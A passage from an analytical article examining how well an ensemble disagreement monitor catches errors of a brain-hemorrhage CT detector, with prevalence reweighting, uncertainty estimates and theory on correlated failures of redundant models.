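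This affects how to interpret the errors. The 117 negative cases that the monitor didn't flag are patients with bleeding whose scans all six networks classified as clean. On the first reading, they would be false positives on healthy brains, which take up some of a radiologist's time. The article from Stanford Medicine seems to use the first reading, since it describes results for "images containing an intracranial hemorrhage" that actually apply to scans the primary model classified as positive.

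By the same counts, the product itself found 783 of 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of 59.5%, and correctly classified 1,544 of 1,604 scans without a bleed, a specificity of 96.3%. It was wrong on 592 scans (20.3%), and 532 of those errors were missed bleeds.

A sensitivity of 59.5% is surprisingly low for a cleared product. The two field tests described earlier found 81.5% and 87.3% for other detectors. The Stanford scans may include an unusual number of small or old bleeds, or the labels may count findings that the vendor never meant its product to report. Fang and colleagues don't discuss the low figure. The low sensitivity matters for the monitor because a weak primary model leaves many errors that a decent second network can catch. A better detector would make fewer errors, and the cases it still got wrong would probably be harder for the sub-models too.

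### How many errors the monitor catches

The simplest rule flags every scan with any disagreement among the six networks. On these scans it catches 454 of the primary model's 592 errors (76.7%). It also flags 1,302 of the 2,919 scans (44.6%), and the primary model was right in almost two thirds of those, which is more false alarms than most departments would accept. The thresholds that Fang and colleagues chose flag far fewer scans. No threshold on the agreement level can catch more errors than the simple rule, because none can catch an error on which all six networks agree.

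The EMM unanimously supported 138 of the primary model's wrong answers. Fang and colleagues put these at 4% of cases, and Stanford Medicine repeats the figure, calling them a "small minority." The more exact figure is 4.7%, and it is a share of all scans, including the 2,327 that the primary model got right. The 138 wrong answers make up 23.3% of the primary model's errors and 8.5% of the answers with unanimous support.

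These percentages are all correct, but they serve different purposes. The hospital's safety officer, who wants to know what share of wrong answers get past the monitor, needs the 23.3%. A radiologist looking at a unanimous answer needs the 8.5% or, better, the figure for that particular answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) distinguishes selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, from generalized risk, which is selective risk multiplied by the share of cases accepted. The 4.7% is the generalized risk (8.5% × 55.4%). It is the share of all cases that would be wrong if the hospital accepted every unanimous answer without further checks and sent the others to a perfect reader.

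When the primary model's answer was "yes", flagging any disagreement caught 39 of 60 errors (65%) but also flagged 19% of the right answers. When its answer was "no", the same rule caught 415 of 532 errors (78%) but flagged 45% of the right answers. On these scans, a unanimous "yes" is quite reliable, but a unanimous "no" is still wrong about one time in eight.

### The same counts at other prevalences

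One time in eight would be alarming in practice, but it applies to a set of scans in which almost half the patients have a bleed. To get a figure for an ordinary department, take the rate at which each cell occurs among patients with and without a bleed and combine the two in a new proportion. All six networks said no to 117 of the 1,315 scans with a bleed (8.9%) and to 847 of the 1,604 without one (52.8%). At a prevalence p, the share of unanimous negatives that are wrong is

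0.089p / (0.089p + 0.528(1 − p)).

Of 10,000 patients at 5% prevalence, 500 have a bleed, and all six networks miss about 44 of them. Another 9,500 have no bleed, and about 5,017 of these get a unanimous "no". The share that is wrong is 44 of 5,061, or 0.9%. The same calculation for the other cells gives this table, again as arithmetic from the paper's counts:

| Prevalence | Any "no" is wrong | Unanimous "no" is wrong | Any "yes" is wrong | Unanimous "yes" is wrong |
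|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (test set) | 25.6% | 12.1% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 15.3% | 6.7% | 12.8% | 6.0% |
| 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 54.4% | 34.1% |

At 5% prevalence, a "no" from the classifier is very likely to be correct even without the monitor, and unanimous agreement lowers the error rate by less than two percentage points. A "yes" is much less reliable. More than half of positive answers are wrong without the monitor, and a third are still wrong when all five sub-models agree. A radiologist in such a department would be badly mistaken to treat agreement among all six models as near-certain evidence of a bleed.

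Prevalence also changes the kind of error the monitor mostly has to catch. In the test set, 90% of the primary model's errors are missed bleeds, but at 5% prevalence, about 64% are false positives.

Fang and colleagues evaluated the EMM at prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They report that the primary model's negative answers were right in 93% of cases at 15% prevalence and 98% at 5%. The table gives 93.1% and 97.8%, which is further evidence that "negative" means the model's answer. Their description of how they set the prevalence contains an error. For 30%, they write that they drew N negative scans and 0.3 × N positive ones, which gives 0.3/1.3, or 23%. The same formula for 15% would give 13%, and the negative answers would then be right in 94% of cases rather than the reported 93%. The error is therefore probably in the written formula and not in the analysis.

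A second discrepancy is more likely to mislead a hospital. The main text assigns a prevalence of 30% to emergency care, 15% to in-patient care and 5% to out-patient care, and both Carey and Stanford Medicine follow it. The team's survey of 8,935 scans, in the methods section, found 34.8% among in-patients, 9.1% among out-patients and 6.5% in the emergency department. One of the two must have the settings mixed up. The survey is more believable because the Danish emergency department described earlier had a prevalence of 7.5%. An emergency department should therefore probably use the 5% row.

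Reweighting also assumes that only the proportions change. An out-patient clinic has fewer bleeds, but they may also be of a different kind, with more old, thin collections of blood and fewer fresh ones after accidents. If the networks miss more of the old ones, 8.9% is too low for that clinic, and recalculating from the Stanford counts would not reveal the error.

### Scores that don't depend on one threshold

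Five sub-models allow five useful rules, ranging from flagging a case only when none of them agrees with the classifier to flagging it unless all five do. Fang and colleagues calculated the areas under two curves to compare versions of the EMM without choosing a rule.

The first score, the error-detection sensitivity–PPV area (ED-SPAUC), is the area under a curve that plots each rule's PPV (the share of its flags that are real errors) against its sensitivity (the share of errors it catches). This is a precision–recall curve with errors as the positive class. The second score, ED-SNAUC, uses specificity and NPV instead, so it measures how well the monitor recognizes right answers. A perfect monitor scores 1 on both.

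A monitor that flagged cases at random would still score above 0, because the share of its flags that were real errors would equal the primary model's error rate under every rule. The first area would be about 0.20 on the full test set and 0.06 at 5% prevalence, and the second would be about 0.80 and 0.94. An ED-SNAUC of 0.95 would therefore be a good result on the full test set but nearly worthless at 5% prevalence, and neither score can be meaningfully compared across prevalences.

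*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) warns that scores come out too high when they treat right answers as the positive class, and that scores treating errors as the positive class can mislead when many errors are easy to detect. The second problem could apply at Stanford, where the primary model missed 40% of the bleeds and at least one sub-model found most of those.

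A common alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for failures. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower agreement level than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half, so a useless monitor scores 0.5 whatever the error rate. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* prefers this measure because it depends less on the accuracy of the monitored model. Fang and colleagues don't report it, but it can be estimated from their counts. If one only distinguishes unanimous cases from the rest, the AUROC is the average of 76.7% (the share of errors flagged) and 63.6% (the share of right answers left alone), or 0.70. Using all six agreement levels would probably raise it a little.

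Chapagai and colleagues measured how well their chest X-ray networks' own scores predicted errors among positive findings, and got between 0.61 and 0.69. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, but 0.70 is a respectable result for a method that uses only the classifier's yes-or-no output.

The AUROC alone doesn't show how much a monitor can reduce risk, because that also depends on the classifier's accuracy. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* combines the AUROC and the accuracy, acc, into a single score, the generalized risk averaged over all thresholds. Raising the AUROC lowers this risk by the increase times acc × (1 − acc). For the Stanford product, that factor is 0.16 on the full test set and 0.05 at 5% prevalence, so the same improvement in AUROC lowers the risk about a third as much where bleeds are rare.

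### How certain the figures are

All of these numbers would be slightly different on another 2,919 scans. Fang and colleagues estimated this variation with the bootstrap, which uses the sample as a stand-in for the population. A program draws scans from the test set at random, returning each one before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the measure of interest on this new set and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

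In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of computing such intervals on 24 imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval can require from a few dozen to several thousand cases. They also note that the width typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many scans.

Each error rate is estimated from only the cases in its own cell. The 3.2% error rate for a unanimous "yes" is based on 21 errors in 653 cases, and a standard formula for proportions gives an interval of about 2% to 5%. The 12.1% rate for a unanimous "no" is based on 117 errors and has an interval of about 10% to 14%. At low prevalence the bootstrap sets contain few bleeds. A set with all 1,604 negatives at 5% prevalence has 84 positives, and all six networks miss seven or eight of those.

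The bootstrap measures only how much a result would vary with the sample of scans. It can't correct wrong labels or show what would happen at another hospital. It also treats the scans as independent. In-patients with a bleed often have several head CTs in a week, and a network that misses the bleed once will probably miss it again. Chapagai and colleagues avoided this problem by resampling patients instead of images wherever they had patient identifiers. Fang and colleagues describe resampling labels and predictions, but don't say whether any patient appears more than once. If many do, the intervals are too narrow.

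### Training data, number of sub-models and network size

The team then trained versions of the monitor on the full 18,370 scans and on 50%, 25% and 5% of them, keeping the share of scans with bleeds at about 41% each time. Error-detection scores generally fell as the training set shrank. According to the preprint, more data stops helping much after about 10,000 studies. In their 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues write that gains begin to level off after roughly 25% of the data (4,592 scans), and Carey also reports near-optimal performance at that size.

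The two statements could both be true. The team tested 4,592 and 9,185 scans and nothing in between, and the curve probably flattens gradually. But the difference matters to a hospital that wants to build a monitor for another disease, because the higher figure means labelling twice as many scans.

Adding sub-models also helped. For the FDA-cleared product, the ED-SPAUC rose as the number of sub-models increased from one to four and then stayed about level, while the ED-SNAUC kept improving up to five. The policy brief calls four to five the most effective number, but no version had more than five, so a larger number might be better, at least for the ED-SNAUC. Part of the gain may come from how the areas are measured. A monitor with one sub-model has only one possible rule, agree or disagree, so its curve has a single point between the two ends. Each additional sub-model adds another rule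 and therefore another point, which usually increases the area even if the new network is no better than the others.

The last experiment tested large and small networks, each trained on either all the data or 918 scans. Large networks trained on all the data generally scored best, and large networks trained on 918 scans generally scored worst, as expected with so little data. At 5% prevalence, however, small networks trained on 918 scans scored best.

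Fang and colleagues suggest that large networks with the full training set had adapted too closely to its 41% prevalence, and so did poorly where bleeds are rare. This is possible, but the small training set had the same prevalence, so the explanation also requires that small networks with little data adapt to it less closely. The shift in the type of error may also contribute. At 5% prevalence most errors are false positives, so a version that is good at rejecting false positives can perform better there even if it is worse at finding bleeds. Chance could also explain the result, because the low-prevalence sets contain few bleeds. This one result is too little evidence for a hospital to conclude that 918 scans are enough.

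### The second primary model and patient subgroups

To check whether the monitor worked well with only one product, the team repeated the tests with an open-source detector that had come second in the RSNA's 2019 contest. This detector examines each slice with a two-dimensional network, then combines the results over the whole scan with an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences. The winner was at most 2.3% better on the leaderboard and would have taken much longer to retrain.

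The team had to retrain the detector because the original version was trained on the same public dataset as the EMM. They used half of the data to train the new detector and the other half to train the sub-models. The retrained detector had higher sensitivity than the commercial one but lower specificity and overall accuracy. The EMM's results were similar, and both error-detection scores improved steadily as the number of sub-models increased.

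This makes it less likely that the findings depend on a quirk of the commercial product. It is only a partly convincing imitation of real deployment, because although the detector and the sub-models learned from different scans, the scans came from the same three hospitals and had labels from the same group of neuroradiologists.

There is much less information about how the monitor works for different groups of patients. The policy brief reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data or because the training and test populations didn't match. Neither the brief nor the preprint gives figures, so a reader can't tell which groups do worse, by how much, or whether the monitor catches fewer of their errors or raises more false alarms. The test set would also be small for comparing groups. A group that makes up 5%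 of the patients would have about seven of the 138 errors that the monitor couldn't flag.

### One hospital, looking back

All of the test scans came from Stanford, one of the three hospitals that supplied the training data. Fang and colleagues call the test set independent, but they don't say when the scans were taken or whether they checked for patients who appear in both the training and test sets. Even if no patients overlap, the sub-models had learned from Stanford's scanners and patients, so another hospital might not get the same results.

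The team did not test the thresholds separately. It chose them with help from expert radiologists, based on the primary model's accuracy at each agreement level, apparently on the same 2,919 scans it then used to measure the benefit. This tends to make thresholds look better than they are. It doesn't affect the counts above, which require no threshold beyond unanimity.

Chapagai and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether saliency maps, heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a network's answer, could reveal the network's errors. They split the test patients at the home hospital into two halves, one to fit the error detector and one to test it. They then applied the detector unchanged at three more hospitals, Stanford and the two in Hanoi, where groups of three to five radiologists had set the labels.

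Testing at external hospitals changed the conclusion. At the home hospital, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors for one of the two networks, after accounting for the network's own confidence. The fitted detector therefore treated such heatmaps as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, and including the heatmaps made error detection worse. Much of the reversal came from differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital, but a monitor would face the same differences, and testing only at the home hospital would not have revealed them.

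A complete reversal seems unlikely for an agreement monitor, since the primary model would have to be right more often when other networks disagreed with it. But the gap between 8.5% and 34.9% could easily be narrower elsewhere.

No published study appears to have tested the monitor prospectively either. The Stanford figures depend on the assumption that a radiologist who reviews a flagged case always gets it right, which nobody has checked in practice. Radiology Partners, a large American group of radiology practices, has announced joint research with the Stanford lab that is to include continuous monitoring in live clinical settings, but the announcement contains no results.

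### How many unanimous cases someone has to read

A hospital that installs such a monitor would want to know how often both models wrongly classify its scans as negative, which is the most dangerous outcome. To measure this, radiologists have to read scans on which the models agree, because checking only the flagged scans never reveals the errors the models share.

Say the hospital wants to assure its staff that a unanimous "no" is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that 300 such scans contained no error at all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if radiologists carefully read 300 unanimous negatives and find no bleed, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, after n cases without an error, the upper limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases. (The bootstrap is no help here.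 If a sample contains no errors, neither does any set drawn from it, and the interval runs from zero to zero.)

The rule applies only when no errors are found. At 5% prevalence, the Stanford counts imply an error rate of 0.9%, so 300 unanimous negatives would contain two or three missed bleeds on average, and the chance of finding none would be only about 7%. Each error raises the limit, because the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 after one error, 6.3 after two and 10.5 after five. A hospital that found five errors in 600 cases could claim a rate below 1.8%. If the true rate is 0.9%, showing that it is below 1% would take well over 10,000 cases.

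The Danish hospital scanned 844 emergency patients in three months. If the EMM performed there as it did at Stanford, about half of them would get a unanimous "no", and the hospital would collect 300 such cases in a little over two months. Collecting 3,000 would take almost two years, and by then the vendor may well have replaced the detector with a new version that needs its own test.

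## Why disagreement signals an error, and why some errors stay hidden

At Stanford, the primary model's error rate was about four times as high when at least one of the five sub-models disagreed with it as when all five agreed. We can explain why with the simplest monitor, which has only one sub-model.

### Two models, two answers

Suppose both models answer only yes or no. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so every disagreement contains an error, although it may be the monitor's.

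Let e be the primary model's error rate, m the monitor's error rate, and c the share of scans that both get wrong. The primary model alone is wrong on e − c of the scans and the monitor alone on m − c, so they disagree on e + m − 2c. It follows that

chance that the primary model is wrong, given disagreement = (e − c) / (e + m − 2c)

chance that the primary model is wrong, given agreement = c / (1 − e − m + 2c)

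share of the primary model's errors caught = (e − c) / e = 1 − c/e.

The ratio c/e is the monitor's error rate on the scans that the primary model gets wrong, and it can differ greatly from m, the monitor's error rate on all scans. The two rates are equal only if the models' errors are independent, in which case c = e × m.

The table shows five invented monitors for a primary model that is wrong on 10% of scans.

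| Monitor | m | c | Disagreements per 1,000 scans | Primary wrong, given disagreement | Primary wrong, given agreement | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 10% | 1% | 180 | 50% | 1.2% | 90% |
| Equally accurate, half its errors shared | 10% | 5% | 100 | 50% | 5.6% | 50% |
| Weaker, independent errors | 30% | 3% | 340 | 20.6% | 4.5% | 70% |
| Weaker, fails on most of the primary's errors | 30% | 8% | 240 | 8.3% | 10.5% | 20% |
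| Coin toss | 50% | 5% | 500 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

When the two models are equally accurate, the primary model is wrong in half of their disagreements, no matter how many errors they share. A hospital that checked only the flagged scans would therefore find the primary model wrong on 50% of them with either of the first two monitors, even though one monitor catches 90% of the primary model's errors and the other catches 50%.

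The correlated monitor raises fewer flags, 100 instead of 180, which the hospital could easily take as good news. Two models with independent errors and an error rate of 5.3% each would also disagree on 10% of scans, and the primary model would be wrong in half of those cases. Only 0.3% of their agreed answers would be wrong, compared with 5.6% for the correlated pair, but the hospital could not tell from the flagged scans which pair it had.

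The weaker monitor with independent errors catches more of the primary model's errors than the accurate monitor with shared errors, but it raises 270 false alarms per 1,000 scans instead of 50. A weak monitor that also fails where the primary model fails is worse than none. With c at 8%, the primary model is wrong on 8.3% of the scans where the two disagree, which is below its overall error rate of 10%, so a flag would make a radiologist doubt an answer that is slightly more reliable than usual. The coin toss catches half of the errors but carries no information about which scans are wrong, so the share of errors caught means little without the number of flags.

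The formulas also apply to patients with a bleed if miss rates replace error rates, and to patients without one if false-positive rates do. They would change if the models had more than two possible answers. For example, if both models also classified the type of hemorrhage, they could be wrong in different ways, and some of the errors they now share would show up as disagreements.

### Difficult cases make separate models fail together

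Training models separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. Software engineers had assumed independent failures in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, showed why that assumption is usually false.

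They considered all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification, and asked what share of them would fail on a particular input. For a head CT, let q(x) be the chance that a network of a given kind fails on scan x, where the chance comes from things like random starting weights. If two such networks are trained separately, they both fail on that scan with probability q(x)². Averaged over all scans,

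c = average of q(x)² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The squared average is how often both models would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every scan is equally difficult. So any variation in difficulty makes the models fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another 60%. The conditions are equally likely, and both coins always face the same one. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of trials instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

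The effect is much larger when a few cases are very difficult. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 scans are so easy that no network fails on them, and that each network has an independent 50% chance of being wrong on each of the other 200. Every network then has an error rate of 10%, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of the difficult scans, which is 50 scans or 5% of the total. These numbers match those of the correlated monitor in the table, even though the networks share no training data and no particular flaw.

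Eckhardt and Lee thought a constant q would be unrealistic in most applications. They also pointed out that programs with low error rates don't necessarily fail independently. In one of their hypothetical examples, programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. If the failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would improve reliability by more than five orders of magnitude. In the example, the improvement is about two orders of magnitude, and getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five.

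Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

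Individually, the programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent (calculated from the study's test statistic). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at different universities also made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles.

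The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other applications. Advocates of N-version programming disputed the result, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The mathematics of varying difficulty doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute, or on whether a programmer or a training algorithm produced the models.

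### What additional sub-models can and can't do

With k sub-models of the same kind as the primary model, an error stays hidden only if all k + 1 models make it, which happens on scan x with probability q(x) to the power k + 1. In the example with 200 coin-toss scans, one sub-model leaves 50 of the primary model's 100 errors hidden. Five sub-models leave about three. (They also flag about 97 of the primary model's correct answers instead of 50, if any disagreement counts as a flag.)

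That large gain depends on the difficult scans being only moderately difficult. If 95% of networks fail on a scan, five sub-models will all repeat the primary model's error 77% of the time, and ten will do so 60% of the time. Adding sub-models therefore exposes far fewer of the errors that nearly all networks make than of those that networks make half the time.

Majority voting does even worse on such scans. Eckhardt and Lee show that when more than half of the possible programs fail on an input, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If a monitor instead flags any disagreement, adding a sub-model can't make it miss an error it already caught, but it will increase false alarms.

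### Models that find different cases difficult

A vendor's detector and a hospital's sub-model are not two networks of the same kind, so each needs its own difficulty function. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied such a mismatched pair, a person reading mammograms and a program that marks suspicious areas for her. If the program misses cancer x with probability q₁(x) and the reader with probability q₂(x), and neither influences the other, then

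c = e × m + covariance of q₁ and q₂,

where e and m are now the two average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the same cancers tend to be difficult for both. If it is zero, the misses are independent. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which means that each tends to succeed where the other fails. Strigini and colleagues note that a program which is especially good at the cancers readers find most difficult could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others.

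The same reasoning suggests how to improve a monitor. In a numerical example with invented but, according to Strigini and colleagues, realistic figures, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% difficult. The program misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. The reader, who sees the program's marks, does better when the program has found the cancer:

| Cancers | Reader's misses when the program found it | Reader's misses when the program missed it |
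|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 40% | 90% |

Together they miss 18.9% of all cancers. If the developers cut the program's misses on easy cancers to a tenth, the combined rate falls only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though easy cancers account for about 60% of the program's misses. Similarly, if an ICH monitor's sub-model gets better at large, bright hemorrhages, its accuracy will rise but it will catch few additional errors, because the primary model already finds most of those hemorrhages.

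In the example, the reader misses 40% of difficult cancers with the program's marks and 90% without them. In real results, such a gap wouldn't necessarily mean that the marks help her. Strigini and colleagues point out that a class of cases may itself mix easier and harder ones. The program and the reader could both succeed on the easier ones and both fail on the rest, even if the marks had no effect. For the same reason, sorting hemorrhages into large and small wouldn't remove all the correlation between two detectors, because some small ones are much fainter than others.

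Testing can also affect the correlation. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen if a hospital kept tuning all its sub-models on the same set of known errors.

### How far the EMM is from independence

The primary model at Stanford missed 532 hemorrhages, and all five sub-models also missed 117 of them, or 22%. If the sub-models failed independently of each other on these scans, each with the same miss rate r, then r⁵ = 0.22 and r is about 74%. Their miss rate across all hemorrhages is clearly lower. All five caught 632 of the 783 hemorrhages that the primary model caught, but at a miss rate of 74% they would all have caught only about one.

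This rules out complete independence, but it assumes that the five sub-models have equal miss rates, which Fang and colleagues don't report. The dependence can also be shown without that assumption. Of the 532 hemorrhages that the primary model missed, all five sub-models missed 117, so their average miss rate on this group was at least 22.0%. Of the 783 that it caught, 151 were missed by at least one sub-model, so their average miss rate on this group was at most 19.3%, even if all five missed all 151. The sub-models therefore did worse on the hemorrhages that the primary model missed.

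The evidence about false positives is weaker. The primary model made 60, and all five sub-models made the same error on 21 of those scans, so their average false-positive rate on the 60 scans was at least 35%. On the clean scans that the primary model got right, their average rate was between 9% and 45%. These ranges overlap, so the counts alone don't prove that the sub-models' false positives are correlated with the primary model's, although it would be surprising if they weren't.

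Varying difficulty can explain the 117 hidden misses without such high miss rates. Suppose each sub-model misses 85% of one half of the 532 hemorrhages and 10% of the other half. All five would then miss about 118 of them, but the average miss rate on these scans would be 47.5% instead of 74%. Many other mixtures would also fit.

The true mixture affects how much adding sub-models would help. In this invented mixture, using ten sub-models instead of five would reduce the hidden misses from 118 to about 52. If the 117 are instead hemorrhages that practically no network of this type can detect, ten sub-models would miss nearly all of them too. Some may also be wrong labels, which no monitor could correct. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, but the agreement levels of individual scans would help. For example, if many of the missed hemorrhages were detected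 by only one of the five sub-models, more sub-models would probably find more of the rest.

### Which scans are difficult

Fang and colleagues reviewed the scans to see which kinds the models agreed on. When all six models were right, the hemorrhage was usually obvious or the brain clearly normal. Partial agreement typically came with subtle hemorrhages, or with features such as calcifications and tumors, which can look like blood on a CT because they are similarly bright. The 138 errors that the monitor couldn't flag were mostly extreme cases of these subtle hemorrhages and lookalikes.

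To measure this, the team used the 281 scans it had annotated in detail. Of these, 210 showed a hemorrhage. The team chose 43 of the other 71 because they contained features that mimic bleeding, and the remaining 28 were normal. A segmentation network outlined each hemorrhage, a radiology resident marked the network's mistakes, and a trained researcher corrected them before the team calculated the hemorrhage volume. The team also recorded each patient's age, gender, brain volume, and head rotation and position, along with the scanner make, slice thickness and several other technical settings.

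The researchers then trained a separate model, a set of decision trees called XGBoost, to predict from these features whether all five sub-models would agree with the primary model. Shapley analysis divides each prediction among the features. Suppose the trees give an average scan a 60% chance of full agreement and a particular scan 90%. The method adds that scan's features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the prediction changes when each one is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders, and the values of all the features add up to the 30 points that need explaining. (In practice, software uses shortcuts instead of going through every order.)

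For scans with a hemorrhage, hemorrhage volume was by far the most important feature. Agreement was higher for larger hemorrhages and for those in more than one compartment of the head. For scans without a hemorrhage, importance was spread more evenly, and brain volume, age and image rotation ranked highest. Features that mimic bleeding lowered agreement.

The result for volume is believable because other detectors show the same pattern. For example, the commercial product Chavoshi and colleagues tested missed small hemorrhages far more often than large ones. If small hemorrhages are hard for detectors in general, q(x) varies with volume and different detectors' misses will be correlated.

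The results for clean scans are much less certain. Seventy-one scans are few for comparing more than a dozen features, and mimics make up 61% of them, far more than in an ordinary department. Several features are also correlated. Brains shrink and calcifications become more common with age, so brain volume and age may partly stand in for each other or for calcium that the annotators recorded separately. The 88 hemorrhages in several compartments were probably also larger than average. Shapley values show which features the decision trees relied on, but those features may not have caused the networks to agree.

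All six models can also agree on a wrong answer. The analysis includes scans where this happened along with those that all six got right, so it can't show what makes an error stay hidden. That would require a similar analysis of only the primary model's errors, comparing those the sub-models caught with those they repeated.

Fang and colleagues suggest reducing shared errors by training the sub-models on synthetic scans with faint hemorrhages, mimics and image artifacts. This would make the sub-models fail less often on the scans where the primary model fails most, reducing the covariance. It should work for errors caused by too few difficult examples in the training data, but the models would still miss a hemorrhage too faint to stand out from the image noise.

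### Estimating an error rate from disagreement alone

Agreement might also make it possible to estimate a model's overall accuracy without labels. For two models with the same error rate e, the disagreement rate is 2(e − c), where c is the share of scans that both get wrong. The rate is zero if they make all their errors on the same scans and 2e if they share none. Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that the disagreement rate is close to e for many kinds of models. For yes-or-no answers, this means that the models share about half of their errors, as in the example with 200 coin-toss scans.

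Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that this holds approximately even for networks trained on the same data. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method for training a network, and it works in small steps on randomly ordered batches of examples. In one experiment, they trained sets of 100 networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. When the networks had different training data and different starting weights, their error rate averaged 33.6% and their disagreement rate 34.8%. When only the order of the training examples differed, the averages were 33.5% and 30.2%.

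Jiang and colleagues also proved that if a network is trained many times with the same procedure and the resulting ensemble is calibrated, the expected disagreement rate between two runs equals the expected error rate of one. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all scans on which a share s of the runs answer yes, a share s actually have a hemorrhage.

For yes-or-no answers, the proof starts with the scans on which each run answers yes with probability s. Two runs disagree on such a scan with probability s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s), because either run can be the one that answers yes. A share s of these scans has a hemorrhage, which a run misses with probability 1 − s. The other 1 − s have none, and a run wrongly answers yes on them with probability s. The error rate is therefore also 2s(1 − s). Since this holds for every value of s, the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal across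 all scans together.

For example, when s = 0.8, 80 of 100 scans have a hemorrhage. On average, a run misses 16 of these and wrongly answers yes on 16 of the 20 clean scans, making 32 errors. Two runs also disagree on an average of 32 scans. These numbers match because calibration makes the truth behave statistically like one more training run, so two runs disagree with each other as often as one run disagrees with the truth.

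If the ensemble isn't perfectly calibrated, the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a measure of its calibration error. This bound is loose. In the photograph experiment, when the models differed in both data and starting weights, the bound was 0.044 and the actual gap was 0.012.

The theorem does not explain why an ensemble should be calibrated. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that, without prior knowledge, checking calibration requires the labelled data that the method is meant to avoid. Kirsch and Gal (2022) show in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can also deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error rate would be most useful.

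A hospital would run into this problem after a change of scanner or patients. Jiang and colleagues tested a comparable change with a dataset that shows the same seven categories as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error rate in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. The method therefore still works after some changes in the data, but these results don't show how to predict which ones without labels.

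A change in prevalence alone can make the disagreement rate differ from the error rate. Suppose an ensemble is calibrated on data like the EMM's training scans, 41% of which had a hemorrhage, and a hospital uses it in a department where 6.5% do. Among the scans on which 80% of runs answer yes, the share with a hemorrhage falls from 80% to about 29%. Two runs still disagree on 32% of these scans, but each run is now wrong on about 63% of them. On scans where only 20% of runs answer yes, the disagreement rate is also 32%, but the error rate is lower, at about 21%. These gaps may partly cancel over all scans, but there is no guarantee.

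### Why the theorem doesn't apply to a vendor's detector

The theorem applies to comparisons between training runs of a single procedure. A vendor's detector comes from a different procedure, with an unknown architecture, unknown data and a cut-off that the vendor chose. Its error rate may be much higher or lower than the sub-models', and how often they disagree doesn't show which.

Suppose a hospital has measured its sub-model's error rate as 10% and finds that the sub-model disagrees with the vendor's detector on 10% of scans. The detector could be perfect, in which case every disagreement is the sub-model's mistake. It could also be wrong on 20% of scans, making all of the sub-model's errors and an equal number of others. Any error rate in between is possible too, and the hospital needs to know c to determine which is correct.

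The five sub-models of the EMM aren't runs of one procedure either, since they have different architectures. Five is also a small number for estimating s. In the photograph experiment, the calibration error was 0.044 for ensembles of 100 networks but 0.206 for ensembles of five made by the same method. At Stanford, 12% of the patients had a hemorrhage when all five sub-models and the primary model predicted no hemorrhage, whereas the rate would be zero when every run of a calibrated ensemble predicted none.

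With three models, a hospital could try to calculate all the error rates from disagreements alone. If the errors are independent, the disagreement rate d₁₂ between models 1 and 2 satisfies

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂),

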